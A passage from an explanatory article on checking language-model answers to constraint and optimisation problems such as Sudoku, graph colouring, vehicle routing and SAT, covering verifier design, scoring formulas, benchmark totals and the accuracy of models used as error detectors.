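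When the optimum is unknown, a verifier can still report the length of the route and a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. One simple bound is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. Removing any link from a tour leaves a set of links that still connects all the cities, so no tour can be shorter than the tree. In the example, the tree has length 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14. From this bound alone, a program can certify that the tour of length 20 is at most 43% longer than the shortest one. The tour is in fact optimal, so the bound is loose here, but it is quick to compute and always valid.

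### Loads and time windows

With several vehicles, the verifier first counts visits across all the routes, as it does for a single tour, and then checks what each vehicle carries. Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, give the standard mathematical form of the capacity rule. For every set *S* of customers with total demand *q*(*S*), at least ⌈*q*(*S*)/*Q*⌉ routes must leave *S*, where *Q* is the capacity of one vehicle and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

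Twenty customers form 1,048,575 such sets, but a verifier has the finished routes, so it can add up the load on each route instead of checking every set. Both tests accept the same routes. If one vehicle's customers need more than *Q*, the rule for that set requires at least two departures, but the vehicle makes only one. Conversely, if no vehicle carries more than *Q*, serving the customers in *S* takes at least ⌈*q*(*S*)/*Q*⌉ vehicles, and each must leave *S* to return to the depot. The formula does not limit the number of vehicles, so a fleet limit, such as two vans, needs a separate test.

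Time windows are the hours during which each customer accepts deliveries. To check them, the program has to follow each vehicle along its route:

```
for each route:
    load = 0, time = 0, here = depot
    for each customer c in order:
        load = load + demand[c]
        time = time + travel[here][c]
        if time > closes[c]: report (route, c, late by time - closes[c])
        time = max(time, opens[c]) + unloading[c]
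        here = c
    if load > capacity: report (route, over by load - capacity)
```

Again, the check takes one step per stop. Other problems with rules about order need the same kind of simulation. Stechly and colleagues check plans with a program called VAL, which carries out the actions in order, testing the preconditions of each, and then tests whether the final state meets the goal.

Suppose a van holds four crates and takes one minute to travel each unit of distance. It must deliver two crates each to customers C and D, and unloading takes two minutes per stop. C is 5 units from the depot, D is 4 units from the depot, and the customers are 3 units apart. C accepts deliveries from minute 8 to minute 12, and D from minute 6 to minute 12. The van leaves the depot at minute 0.

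| Route | Stop | Arrives | Starts unloading | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then D | C | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| | D | 13 | late by 1 | |
| D, then C | D | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| | C | 11 | 11 | 13 |

Both routes have length 12 and carry four crates, so the distance and capacity checks give the same result for each. Only the second route meets the time windows. The report for the first route lists D as late, but the delay comes from the van's three-minute wait at C. On a longer route, a single delay can make every later stop late, so it makes sense to show the first late stop separately from the rest.

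The second route passes because the pseudocode follows the usual convention that unloading must start within the window. If the customer wants the van gone by minute 12, the same route fails because the van leaves C at minute 13. The prompt and the verifier must use the same convention, or the verifier will reject candidates that follow the instructions.

The verifier must also match the kind of routing problem. Xiu and colleagues list variants that relax rules a standard verifier enforces. In split delivery, several vehicles may share one customer's order, so the verifier has to allow a customer on two routes and add up the deliveries. In open routing, vehicles do not return to the depot, so a test for closed routes would reject every correct answer. Other variants add rules, such as a maximum length for each route or stops to recharge electric vans. A verifier for the standard problem would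 wrongly accept some candidates that break these rules.

### Claims that no solution exists

None of these checks applies when the model answers that the instance has no solution. Whether that answer is right depends on the instance alone:

| Output | The instance has a solution | The instance has none |
|---|---|---|
| "No solution exists" | False claim of impossibility | Correct |
| A candidate | Correct if it passes the constraint check, otherwise an invalid solution | Always an invalid solution |

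The verifier can give identical reports for the two kinds of invalid solution. Adding the edges 0–3 and 1–3 to the five-vertex graph connects vertices 0, 1, 2 and 3 all to one another, so three colours are no longer enough. The candidate 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 still has just one conflict, 0–2, so the verifier's output is the same as before. That report is useful on the original graph, where one change fixes the colouring, but a system that keeps asking for corrections on the new graph will never get a valid colouring.

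For small graphs, a program can check a claim of impossibility by trying every colouring. With three colours, there are 243 colourings for five vertices and 19,683 for nine, the size in Lyria. If none passes the constraint check, the claim is correct. For larger instances, the verifier needs either an exact solver, which rules out large groups of candidates at once, or a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check quickly.

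The four vertices 0, 1, 2 and 3 are such a certificate. A program can check them with six look-ups, so a model that answers that a colouring is impossible could supply them as proof. Not every impossible graph contains such a group. A ring of five vertices needs three colours, so adding a vertex with edges to all five produces a graph that needs four, but no four of its vertices all have edges to one another.

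Simple arithmetic is enough to show that some instances have no solution. Wang and colleagues use it for minor embedding, in which each vertex of one graph becomes a connected chain of at most *L* vertices in another. If no vertex in the second graph has more than Δ edges, a chain of *s* vertices has at most *s*Δ edge ends. Connecting the chain uses at least 2(*s* − 1) of them, which leaves at most *s*(Δ − 2) + 2 for links to other chains. With Δ = 6 and *L* = 3, the limit is 14, so an instance that contains a vertex with 15 neighbours is impossible. Two further tests check whether the smallest possible chains would use more vertices or edges than the second graph has.

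An instance that fails any of these three tests is certainly impossible. One that passes them all may still be impossible, and Wang and colleagues send it to an exact solver.

The same caution applies to vehicle capacity. If three customers need three crates each and a van holds five, the job takes three vans because no van can serve two customers, even though the total of nine crates is below the combined capacity of two vans.

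A false claim of impossibility is easier to deal with, because a valid solution found by any method refutes it. Wang and colleagues ran a search called Feasibility Jump, which starts from some assignment and repeatedly changes one variable to reduce the violations. It found valid colourings for 95% of their solvable three-colouring instances when run from random starts with a 30-second limit, taking about two seconds on average. A detector could run such a search whenever a model answers "impossible", and would refute most false claims on graphs like these.

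A solution may still exist when a search fails to find one. Suppose 100 graphs have a solution and 100 do not. The search would fail on about 5 of the solvable graphs and all of the unsolvable ones, so about one failure in 21 would be on a solvable graph. The methods that are best at finding solutions may also be unable to prove that none exists. On minor embedding, a heuristic mode of the solver Gurobi solved 72.8% of the solvable instances, compared with 54.6% for the default mode, which had twice the time limit. But only the default mode can certify that an instance is impossible.

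It is worth separating false claims from invalid solutions, because models differ greatly in which error they make. The results of Wang and colleagues for solvable three-colouring instances include the share that each model judged solvable and the share for which it gave a valid colouring. If both figures come from the same graphs, as they appear to, the outcomes divide as follows:

| Model | Not judged solvable | Invalid colouring | Valid colouring |
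|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one attempt | 16% | 82% | 2% |

The first column may include a few unreadable outputs. GPT-5.2 and the fine-tuned model both fail on at least 96% of the graphs, but a list of conflicting edges would help only the fine-tuned model, since GPT-5.2 rarely offers a colouring to correct. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning judges a graph solvable, its colouring is usually valid, so most of its errors are solvable graphs it judged impossible, which a quick search could expose. The fine-tuned model also judged about 18% of the impossible graphs solvable. Any colouring it offered for those would fail the edge check, but the error report would not show that the graph has no valid colouring.

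## What the detector reports and how it becomes a score

A verifier can report anything from the single word "fail" to a list of every conflict. People need the list to correct a candidate solution, but to compare several models they have to reduce it to a number. This discards some of the information in the list, and the choice of what to discard can determine which candidate or model scores higher.

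### Levels of report

Here again is the 4×4 Sudoku candidate with a 3 and a 2 swapped in its second row:

```
1 2 3 4
2 4 1 3
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

A verifier that checks rows, then columns, then blocks could report it in any of these ways. The last number in each triple is 1 for a column conflict and 2 for a block conflict.

| Level | Report |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail |
| First error | (2, 1, 1) |
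| At most three errors | (2, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1), (2, 4, 1) |
| All errors | The same three, then (3, 4, 1), (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2), (2, 4, 2) |
| Counts | 0 row errors, 4 column errors, 4 block errors |
| Graded score | 66.7 out of 100 |

The graded score is the share of rows, columns and blocks that hold all four digits, here 8 out of 12.

A pass-or-fail result is enough to decide whether to use an answer, but it does not distinguish between wrong candidates. Reporting only the first error saves time because the program can stop there, but which error comes first depends on the order of the loops. A program that started with the blocks would report (1, 2, 2), a cell that holds a correct clue.

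Tang and colleagues set Lyria's limit at three errors in their main experiments. In this example, that limit leaves (2, 4) in the report without the cell it conflicts with. It also removes every block conflict, including the one with the clue at (1, 2), which is the evidence that the 2 at (2, 1) is wrong. A limit on whole conflicts, with at least one of each type, would give more information in the same length. This example doesn't show whether a model would make good use of the extra detail.

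This candidate has eight triples, six cells in conflict, four repeated digits and two wrong cells. Any of these could be the "number of errors", so the detector's documentation needs to define the term.

### Graded scores for Sudoku

On single attempts at Sudoku, a pass rate would put every model in the main Lyria experiment at zero, so Tang and colleagues use graded scores to show how close each one came. Let *R*, *C* and *B* be the numbers of rows, columns and blocks that contain all nine digits. Then:

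score = 100 × (*R* + *C* + *B*) / 27

penalised score = 100 × ∛(*R*/9 × *C*/9 × *B*/9)

| Grid | *R* | *C* | *B* | Score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong cell | 8 | 8 | 8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Two cells swapped in a row, in different blocks | 9 | 7 | 7 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Two cells swapped in a row, in the same block | 9 | 7 | 9 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Every row is 1 to 9 in order | 9 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

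The last grid shows why there is a penalised score. A model can fill every row correctly without accounting for columns or blocks and still get a third of the marks under the plain score. The penalised score is the geometric mean of the three parts, so it is zero if any part is zero.

Neither score measures how many cells are wrong. A grid with two wrong cells can score higher than a grid with one, as the table shows. Changing every 9 in a correct grid to an 8 lowers both scores to 0, because every row, column and block loses its 9. Yet 72 of the 81 cells are still right. Both scores also leave out the clues, as Lyria's correctness formula does, so a valid solution to a different puzzle scores 100.

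### Graded scores for colourings

For graph colouring, Lyria's score is the percentage of edges whose ends have different colours. The penalised score also depends on *k′*, the number of colours used. With *k* colours allowed and *n* vertices, the penalised score equals the plain score if *k′* ≤ *k* and is 0 if *k′* ≥ *n*. In between, it is the plain score times 1 − (*k′* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*). These are the results for the graph with five vertices, six edges and three permitted colours:

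| Colouring | Colours used | Conflicts | Score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With the penalty, giving every vertex its own colour no longer scores well, but guessing still does. If a program picks one of three colours at random for each vertex, the two ends of an edge match a third of the time, so the average score is 66.7. In single attempts, Tang and colleagues measured penalised scores of 73 for GPT-4o-mini and 68 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is about what guessing would give. On Sudoku, a grid of random digits scores close to 0, so comparing GPT-4o-mini's 39 on Sudoku with its 73 on colouring does not show which problem it handles better.

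### Graded scores for routes

Let *E* be a route's excess distance as a fraction of the shortest tour, with a ceiling of 3, and let *M* be the number of missing cities out of *n*. Lyria's penalised score is 100 × min(1 − *E*/3, 1 − *M*/*n*). On the five-city map whose shortest tour has length 20, it gives:

| Route | Length | Missing cities | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
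| 0, 2, 3, 2, 4, 1, 0 | 24 | 0 | 93.3 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2, 4, 0 | 29.5 | 0 | 84.1 |
| 0, 2, 3, 2, 4, 0 | 18 | 1 | 80 |

Taking the smaller of the two terms keeps the last route from scoring higher just because it is short. But the second route, which breaks the rules by visiting city 2 twice, still scores higher than the third, which is a legal tour.

Such reversals are easier with ten cities, as in Lyria's experiments. GPT-4o-mini's single attempts left out almost no cities and were 64% too long on average, for a score of 79. A short route that skipped two cities would score 80. Lyria uses this score to choose which candidates to develop further, so it would rank the route that skips two cities higher. A safer rule would rank every feasible candidate above every infeasible one and use the score only to order candidates within each group.

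### Format failures in the totals

All of these formulas need a readable candidate. The prompt for Lyria's LLM-based scorer assigns 0 to unreadable output and discourages the model from giving 0 to anything else. A 0 from the programmed Sudoku formula does not show whether the output was readable, because the grid with its 9s changed also gets 0.

Benchmarks face a similar choice when they add up results. They can count an unreadable output as wrong, drop it from the total or ask the model again. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, publish enough detail to compare these policies. They gave twelve models 329 combinatorial problems, 228 of which have a solution. The model had to state a solution or answer that none exists, and a solver checked any solution against the constraints. These are the results for five of the models, working without tools:

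| Model | Correct | Wrong verdict | Invalid solution | No usable answer | Correct, of all | Correct, of usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 59 | 66.9% | 81.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 191 | 101 | 32 | 5 | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 170 | 18 | 51 | 90 | 51.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 118 | 14 | 23 | 174 | 35.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 75 | 175 | 18 | 18.5% | 19.6% |

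A wrong verdict means the model claimed a solution where none exists, or the reverse. The "no usable answer" column combines outputs that hit the length limit or did not parse, and a few other failures.

If every failure counts as wrong, Grok beats Gemini by 58.1% to 51.7%. However, 56 of Gemini's outputs did not parse, while all of Grok's did. Dropping those 56 leaves Gemini with 170 correct out of 273, or 62.3%, ahead of Grok. Dropping the unfinished outputs as well raises Kimi from 35.9% to 76.1%, second only to GPT-5.5 among the twelve models. That figure is too high, since Kimi answered fewer than half of the problems and probably finished the easier ones more often.

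Retrying falls between the two policies. If Gemini's parsing failures were random, one more attempt at each of the 56 would add about 29 correct answers, raising its score to 60.5%, still ahead of Grok. But Pati and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next token, so sending the same prompt again might reproduce the failure. Retries also give one model more attempts than another, so a fair comparison should state how many each had.

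A lenient parser can change a ranking too. In a second experiment, the models could run Python code and had to submit their answers by calling a function. When a model did not call it, the software searched the model's last message for an answer. GPT-5.5 skipped the call on 88 problems, and the search recovered 67 correct answers. These raised its score from 60.5% to 80.9% and moved it from third place, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to first. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B made the call on only four problems, so nearly all of its 120 correct answers came from the search.

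As with the feasibility rate, a user needs the figure that counts unusable outputs as wrong, and a developer also needs to know how many outputs were unusable.

### Why an optimality gap needs a feasibility rate

For problems with an objective, papers usually report the feasibility rate and the average optimality gap. An infeasible answer has no meaningful gap, so each model's average covers only the instances it answered feasibly, and these differ between models. Liu and colleagues' results on older general-purpose models, from 2024 and early 2025, show how misleading the gap can be by itself.

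| Problem | Model | Feasible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0.00% |
| Independent set | GPT-4o | 8% | 11.70% |
| Travelling salesman | o3-mini | 91% | 306% |
| Travelling salesman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 24.53% |
| Vehicle routing | Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 180.91% |
| Vehicle routing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 38.34% |

The independent set problem is to find the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. GPT-4o-mini never produced a valid set, so it has no gap to average. The table lists its gap as 0.00, the best figure for that problem, where a dash would have been clearer.

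The feasibility rate can also mislead, because listing the cities in numerical order always gives a feasible tour. On a map of about 40 random cities, such a tour is roughly four times as long as the shortest one, and o3-mini's tours were about that long on average. The nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, had average gaps of 19% to 26% in the same paper.

One way to combine the two numbers is to suppose that a simple algorithm takes over whenever the model fails. For vehicle routing, that could be the nearest-neighbour rule, which had a gap of about 20%. Qwen's average gap would then be 0.61 × 181 + 0.39 × 20, or about 118%, and Claude's would be 0.30 × 38 + 0.70 × 20, or about 25%. Claude's average is much lower even though it fails more often, but using the nearest-neighbour rule every time would have been better than either.

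Tso and colleagues combine the two differently, by counting answers that are both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum. No model in ConstraintBench exceeds 30.5% on this measure, although the best one gives feasible answers on 65% of tasks.

### Scoring verdicts

When some instances have no solution, a model can gain marks by always giving the same verdict. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas and found that many tended to call every formula satisfiable. If 90 out of 100 formulas are satisfiable, always answering "satisfiable" gives 90% accuracy and an F1 score of 94.7%. F1 combines the share of "satisfiable" verdicts that are right with the share of satisfiable formulas that the model identifies.

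Their remedy is to test formulas in pairs. The two formulas in a pair differ as little as possible, but one is satisfiable and the other is not. The model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0% and guessing at random scores 25% on average. Zhang and colleagues found that this score tracked how often a model's proposed assignments satisfied the formula. By this measure, the models had very limited ability on 3-SAT with more than about 25 variables, and even GPT-5, one of the strongest, got worse as the formulas grew. On 2-SAT, a related problem with a known fast algorithm, GPT-5 and some other reasoning models still scored very highly with more than 50 variables.

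MathConstraint has no such pairs, and answering "no solution" every time would score 30.7%. This affects how to interpret Grok's second place, because at least 94 of its 101 wrong verdicts were claims that a solvable problem has no solution. GPT-5.5 was right on 62% of the 228 solvable problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro (46%), Claude Opus 4.7 (45%) and Grok (43%) were too close to rank.

The independent set problems in MathConstraint are a more extreme case, since 21 of the 22 have no solution. Grok and GPT-OSS-120B both scored 95% on them, the same as a program that always answers "no".

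### Where the models of 2026 stand

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in MathConstraint without tools, but its results varied widely by problem type. In the table, "verdict right" is the share of problems for which it correctly judged whether a solution exists.

| Problem | Instances | Correct | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a graph with a given degree and no short cycles | 32 | 94% | 94% |
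| Find a large group of vertices that are all joined | 26 | 73% | 73% |
| Schedule golfers so that no two play together twice | 16 | 50% | 100% |
| Colour a graph | 22 | 41% | 91% |
| Number vertices so that all edge differences are distinct | 21 | 24% | 38% |
| Build a ±1 sequence unlike its shifted copies | 14 | 7% | 14% |

In colouring and golf scheduling, the model nearly always judged correctly whether a solution exists but often failed to produce one. No other model scored above 41% on colouring. There were only two Sudokus; GPT-5.5 solved one, and the other eleven models solved neither.

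These figures understate what the models can do on ordinary problems, because Pati and colleagues included a problem only if at least one of six leading models failed it. On an easier set of 266 problems, the same six scored between 72.6% and 87.6%. Some of the easier problems came with part of the solution filled in, like the clues in a Sudoku, and the verifier required answers to keep those values. GPT-5.5 solved 76% of these and 95% of the other solvable problems. The two groups may contain different types of problem, so the clues may not explain the gap. The tests date from spring 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

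Tso and colleagues found an even wider spread for business problems. The six models in ConstraintBench averaged a feasibility rate of 85.0% for choosing facility locations and 0.8% for assigning crews. In facility location, as in vehicle routing, the models often satisfied every constraint but never came within 0.1% of the optimum.

Access to code narrows the differences between models. When the models in MathConstraint could run Python with general-purpose solvers, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet had no extended reasoning in these tests, and most of its errors without tools were invalid solutions, which a solver can prevent. Sonnet needed many rounds of code to reach 70.5%. The limit was eight, and when Pati and colleagues rescored the same runs as if they had ended after four, its accuracy fell to 33.7%. The 33.7% is a lower bound, because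 nobody had told the model how many rounds it had.

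## Language models as error detectors

Someone has to write a rule as code before a program can check it. This takes minutes for Sudoku or graph colouring, but many planning problems come with rules in ordinary prose, such as "avoid giving anyone too many night shifts in a row". A language model can read such a rule alongside a proposed rota. Tang and colleagues recommend an LLM-based detector for problems without an external verifier, if the model can identify errors accurately. Its accuracy depends on how capable it is, how much calculation the rules require and whether it can run code.

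### Prompting a model to find errors

Lyria's detector prompts for Sudoku, colouring and routes share one layout. Each tells the model that it is an expert, states the rules in words, supplies the instance and the candidate solution, and lists the permitted reports: a fixed message for a format failure, a list of errors, or "No errors". As in Lyria's prompts for solving, the model can reason freely before giving its report in a code block. For example, the Sudoku error "1,0,col" means a column conflict in the first cell of the second row, since numbering starts at 0.

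The model's task in the Sudoku prompt is to give "the positions of the wrong numbers", but the verifier lists cells in conflict. In the earlier 4×4 candidate with two swapped digits, six cells are in conflict and only two are wrong. A model that solved the puzzle and reported just those two cells would be following its instructions and giving a more useful report than the verifier's. But a grader using the verifier's list would mark four cells as missed.

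These prompts work only if their author can state the rules. *SETS* (2025) uses a more general prompt for planning tasks described in prose. The model lists all the constraints it finds in the task, checks the proposed solution against each one with a justification, and states on the last line whether the solution is correct or incorrect. However, the model will never check a constraint it left off its list.

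Asking for the check in a separate call can help, even when the same model solves and checks. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax cases, including contradictory ones on which the correct response was to abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained on 7.4% of the contradictory cases when solving them, and on 70.7% when a separate call asked only whether the case was consistent. For Claude Sonnet, the rate rose from 43.2% to 78.4%. Even with the separate call, both models missed more than a fifth of the contradictions.

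A model can also state a rule correctly and then misapply it. In an example from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a girl earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four, but the proposed solution pays her for every mowing. The checking model quoted the rule word for word, marked the formula as matching it and passed the solution. A user who saw the quotation might well trust the verdict.

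### GPT-4 on colourings, sums and plans

Stechly and colleagues ran the best-known tests of language models as error detectors, using GPT-4. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is still instructive because they counted false acceptances and false rejections separately and examined the model's explanations as well as its verdicts.

One study tested GPT-4 on five colourings of each of 100 small graphs. One was correct, one was a correct colouring with a vertex changed to match a neighbour, one had no conflicts but used too many colours, one was random, and one was GPT-4's own attempt. Eighteen of GPT-4's attempts were also correct, making 118 correct colourings out of 500. The prompt listed each edge in its own sentence, and GPT-4 had to either confirm that the colouring was correct or name the adjacent vertices with the same colour.

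GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings (95.8%) and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones (6.5%). The false acceptance rate was low because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything. Only five of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time.

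The explanations show that this typically happened because GPT-4 claimed that an edge joined two vertices of the same colour when none did. For example, the colouring 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 is valid for the earlier graph with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2. Vertices 0 and 3 have the same colour, but no edge joins them. In a typical error, GPT-4 would claim that they share an edge and reject the colouring. GPT-4 invented at least one edge in its responses to 72 of the 100 colourings prepared as correct, and it misstated a vertex's colour in 29. It invented edges less often for random colourings, probably because these have so many real conflicts that even a guessed conflict is often real.

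Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) give more detail in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, an earlier paper on the same experiment. In about a quarter of the cases, GPT-4 rejected the colouring with an explanation that matched the graph, and it did so only when it named at most one edge. It flagged only 10% of the colourings that used too many colours.

GPT-4 did much better on the Game of 24, where the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and on Blocksworld, where the solver plans a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Stechly and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

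| Task | Correct candidates rejected | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Graph colouring, reasoning first | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Game of 24, reasoning first | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Blocksworld, reasoning first | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in the Game of 24 but required 17 times as much output. It helped less with colourings. GPT-4 still rejected most of the correct ones, but its acceptances were now informative, since 47 of the 88 colourings it accepted were correct. The last row shows a version of Blocksworld with the same rules and moves but misleading names, where GPT-4 again rejected almost everything. The names would not affect a program such as VAL.

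A language model can reach the right verdict on a solution even when it miscalculates. When GPT-4 was asked for the value of a random Game of 24 expression and then whether it equalled 24, its verdict was right 95.5% of the time, but its value was right only 48.8% of the time. Most random expressions do not equal 24, so a miscalculation seldom changes the verdict. When the prompt asked for the value without mentioning 24, the share of correct values rose to 60.3%, so mentioning the target seems to have interfered with the arithmetic.

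*When Verification Fails* (2026) measured the same problem on graduate-level science questions. A model rejected 75 of 129 wrong answers but identified the error in only 19 of those 75. The other 56 rejections are still useful to a system that only needs to discard bad candidates, but their explanations are misleading if the system passes them on as advice for the next attempt.

### Whether checking is easier for a model

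Stechly and colleagues dispute the common assumption that a model must be better at checking than at solving because checking takes less computation. That argument applies to a system that carries out the check, and they suspect that models instead do something closer to retrieving familiar text. If so, a problem's difficulty for an algorithm is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. The result for disguised names fits their view, since new names change the text but not the computation.

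Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, take the opposite position. They assume that checking is easier for models than solving, partly on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with the majority. This argument is weak because agreeing with an opinion about algorithms doesn't give a model the ability to run them. In their experiments, they gave models a possible answer, which could be as arbitrary as "1" for every mathematics problem, and asked them to verify it before solving the problem. This improved accuracy on mathematics and science questions and increased output by 20–50%. It also cut Gemini 3 Pro Preview's errors on a hard science test by about 30%.

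These gains show that attempting a check can improve a solution, but not that the model's verdicts are accurate. The supplied answer is nearly always wrong, and Wu and Yao attribute the benefit to writing out conditions that the model would otherwise have overlooked. A model could benefit in this way and still be unreliable at judging a nearly correct Sudoku grid.

Neither general claim fits all the evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ability to check answers varied with how much work checking took compared with solving the problem. On a task about reading DNA sequences, models almost never produced a correct answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. On networks of electrical resistors, where checking an answer means recalculating it, models made systematic checking errors even after extended work. By this reasoning,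 duplicate digits in a row of a grid should be among the easier errors for a model to find, and wrong arrival times on a long delivery route among the harder ones.

### Reasoning models and invented edges

Since GPT-4, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested six such models on graph colouring. They used 500 random graphs with eight vertices and 14 to 23 edges, and asked for a colouring with four colours or the answer "impossible". A valid colouring existed for 306 of the graphs. Each problem was worded in two ways, one about vertices and edges and the other about friends who don't want to wear the same colour shirt to a party. Each model answered every version five times, giving 2,500 answers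 per wording.

OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both on their highest reasoning setting, made no errors on the mathematical wording. On the party wording, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini made five, which consisted of two distinct answers repeated word for word. Other models did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the party wording.

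Most of the errors were claims that a colourable graph was impossible to colour, and many of these involved invented edges. For DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematical wording, 33 of its 39 false "impossible" answers would have been right if the edges it invented had been real. The same was true of only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini on its low setting, so that model must have made other kinds of errors too. These counts are rough lower bounds, because the software that searched the models' reasoning for invented edges could miss some.

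Models do not always reason as their written reasoning suggests, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that relied only on the final answers. The invented edge was most often 6–7, which joins the two highest-numbered vertices, so they generated colourable graphs that lacked this edge and would become impossible to colour if it were added. Error rates rose for almost every model, which is good evidence that the invented edges caused errors and were not just a feature of the explanations.

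These results concern solving, so their relevance to detection is an inference. A model can hardly give thousands of correct answers about colourings without keeping track of the edges, which is most of what checking a colouring requires. The best reasoning models of 2025 could therefore probably check small colourings far more accurately than GPT-4 did. However, graphs with 23 edges or fewer are very small. When Heyman and Zylberberg gave the two best models graphs with twelve vertices and six colours, errors became much more frequent but still affected no more than a few percent of answers.

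The type of mistake also matters, because an invented edge can make a detector reject a valid colouring, while a forgotten edge can make it accept an invalid one. In the five-vertex example, four of the ten pairs of vertices have no edge between them, and two of those four pairs share a colour. A model that invented one of the four missing edges at random would therefore reject the valid colouring half the time. Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten edges, which are harder to find in a model's reasoning, but they saw indirect signs that these were much rarer than invented ones.

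### Finding errors in vehicle-routing data

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested models on errors that require more calculation. They checked the input data and not the solutions. For each of 48 kinds of vehicle-routing problem, they took 20 valid data files and planted up to 200 errors in them. They then asked GPT-4.1 to find the errors by reading the file. On the simpler kinds of problem, its success depended heavily on the type of error:

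| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Missing, duplicated or out-of-range entries | 90–99% |
| Demand too large for the vehicle | 83–92% |
| The same, where some customers return goods | 61–64% |
| Customer beyond the distance limit | 0% |
| Time window that no vehicle can meet | 0% |

An example shows why the last two are so different. Suppose the depot is at (0, 0), a vehicle holds 100 crates and the file lists a customer at (30, 40). If the customer's demand is 120 crates, the model only has to compare two numbers in the file. If instead the customer accepts deliveries between times 35 and 45, the error becomes visible only after calculating that the customer is √(30² + 40²) = 50 units away. Zhang and colleagues planted time-window errors this way, closing each window at 0.9 times the travel distance. They set the distance limits only 0.1 below the longest round trip, so a rough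 estimate could easily miss the violation.

Detection also got worse as the files became more complicated. GPT-4.1 found 87% of the errors when a problem had one type of constraint and 22% when it had six. Going from 50 stops to 100 usually lowered the rate by a few points. The number of errors in a file could matter more. In one kind of problem with returned goods, the rate fell from 82% with five errors to 56% with fifteen.

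Zhang and colleagues then had the model write a program to do the analysis. It works as follows:

1. The model identifies the type of problem, its constraints and the sections that a valid file should contain, then compares its answer with the file.
2. It plans a set of checks, with one function for each.
3. It writes the functions in Python, and the system runs them. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model for a correction.
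4. The model reads the program's findings together with the original file and writes a report that gives the location of each error and a proposed correction.

With this method, GPT-4.1 found at least 90% of the errors in each of the 48 kinds of problem. For the kind with the most constraints, the rate rose from 31% to 98%. Asking the model to think step by step had much less effect. On the basic problem with time windows, it raised the rate from 66.5% to 69%, compared with 95% for the program. Running the program took hardly any longer than reading the file directly.

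Using a program also eliminated false alarms. On valid files for seven kinds of problem, GPT-4.1 reported 31 nonexistent errors when it checked the files by reading them and none when it used a program. Twenty-four of the 31 were in problems with returned goods, where demand can legitimately be negative.

The near-perfect results partly reflect the design of the test. The prompt for the code specifies the check needed to reveal the planted distance and time-window errors, namely whether a vehicle can travel from the depot to each customer. The final prompt also includes an instruction to assume that the capacity and distance limit are correct, which real data do not guarantee. In a harder test, where one customer's entry could contain several errors, the rates with a program were 87–97.5%, still above the 58–90% for reading.

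The models are also fairly old. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but newer models with extended reasoning might find more of the distance errors by reading. When checking solutions, a detector that cannot tell whether a van can reach one customer in time is unlikely to track a van through ten stops, which takes a similar calculation for every leg plus a running total. A program could do this with the short loop given earlier.

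### Judging by reading and judging by program

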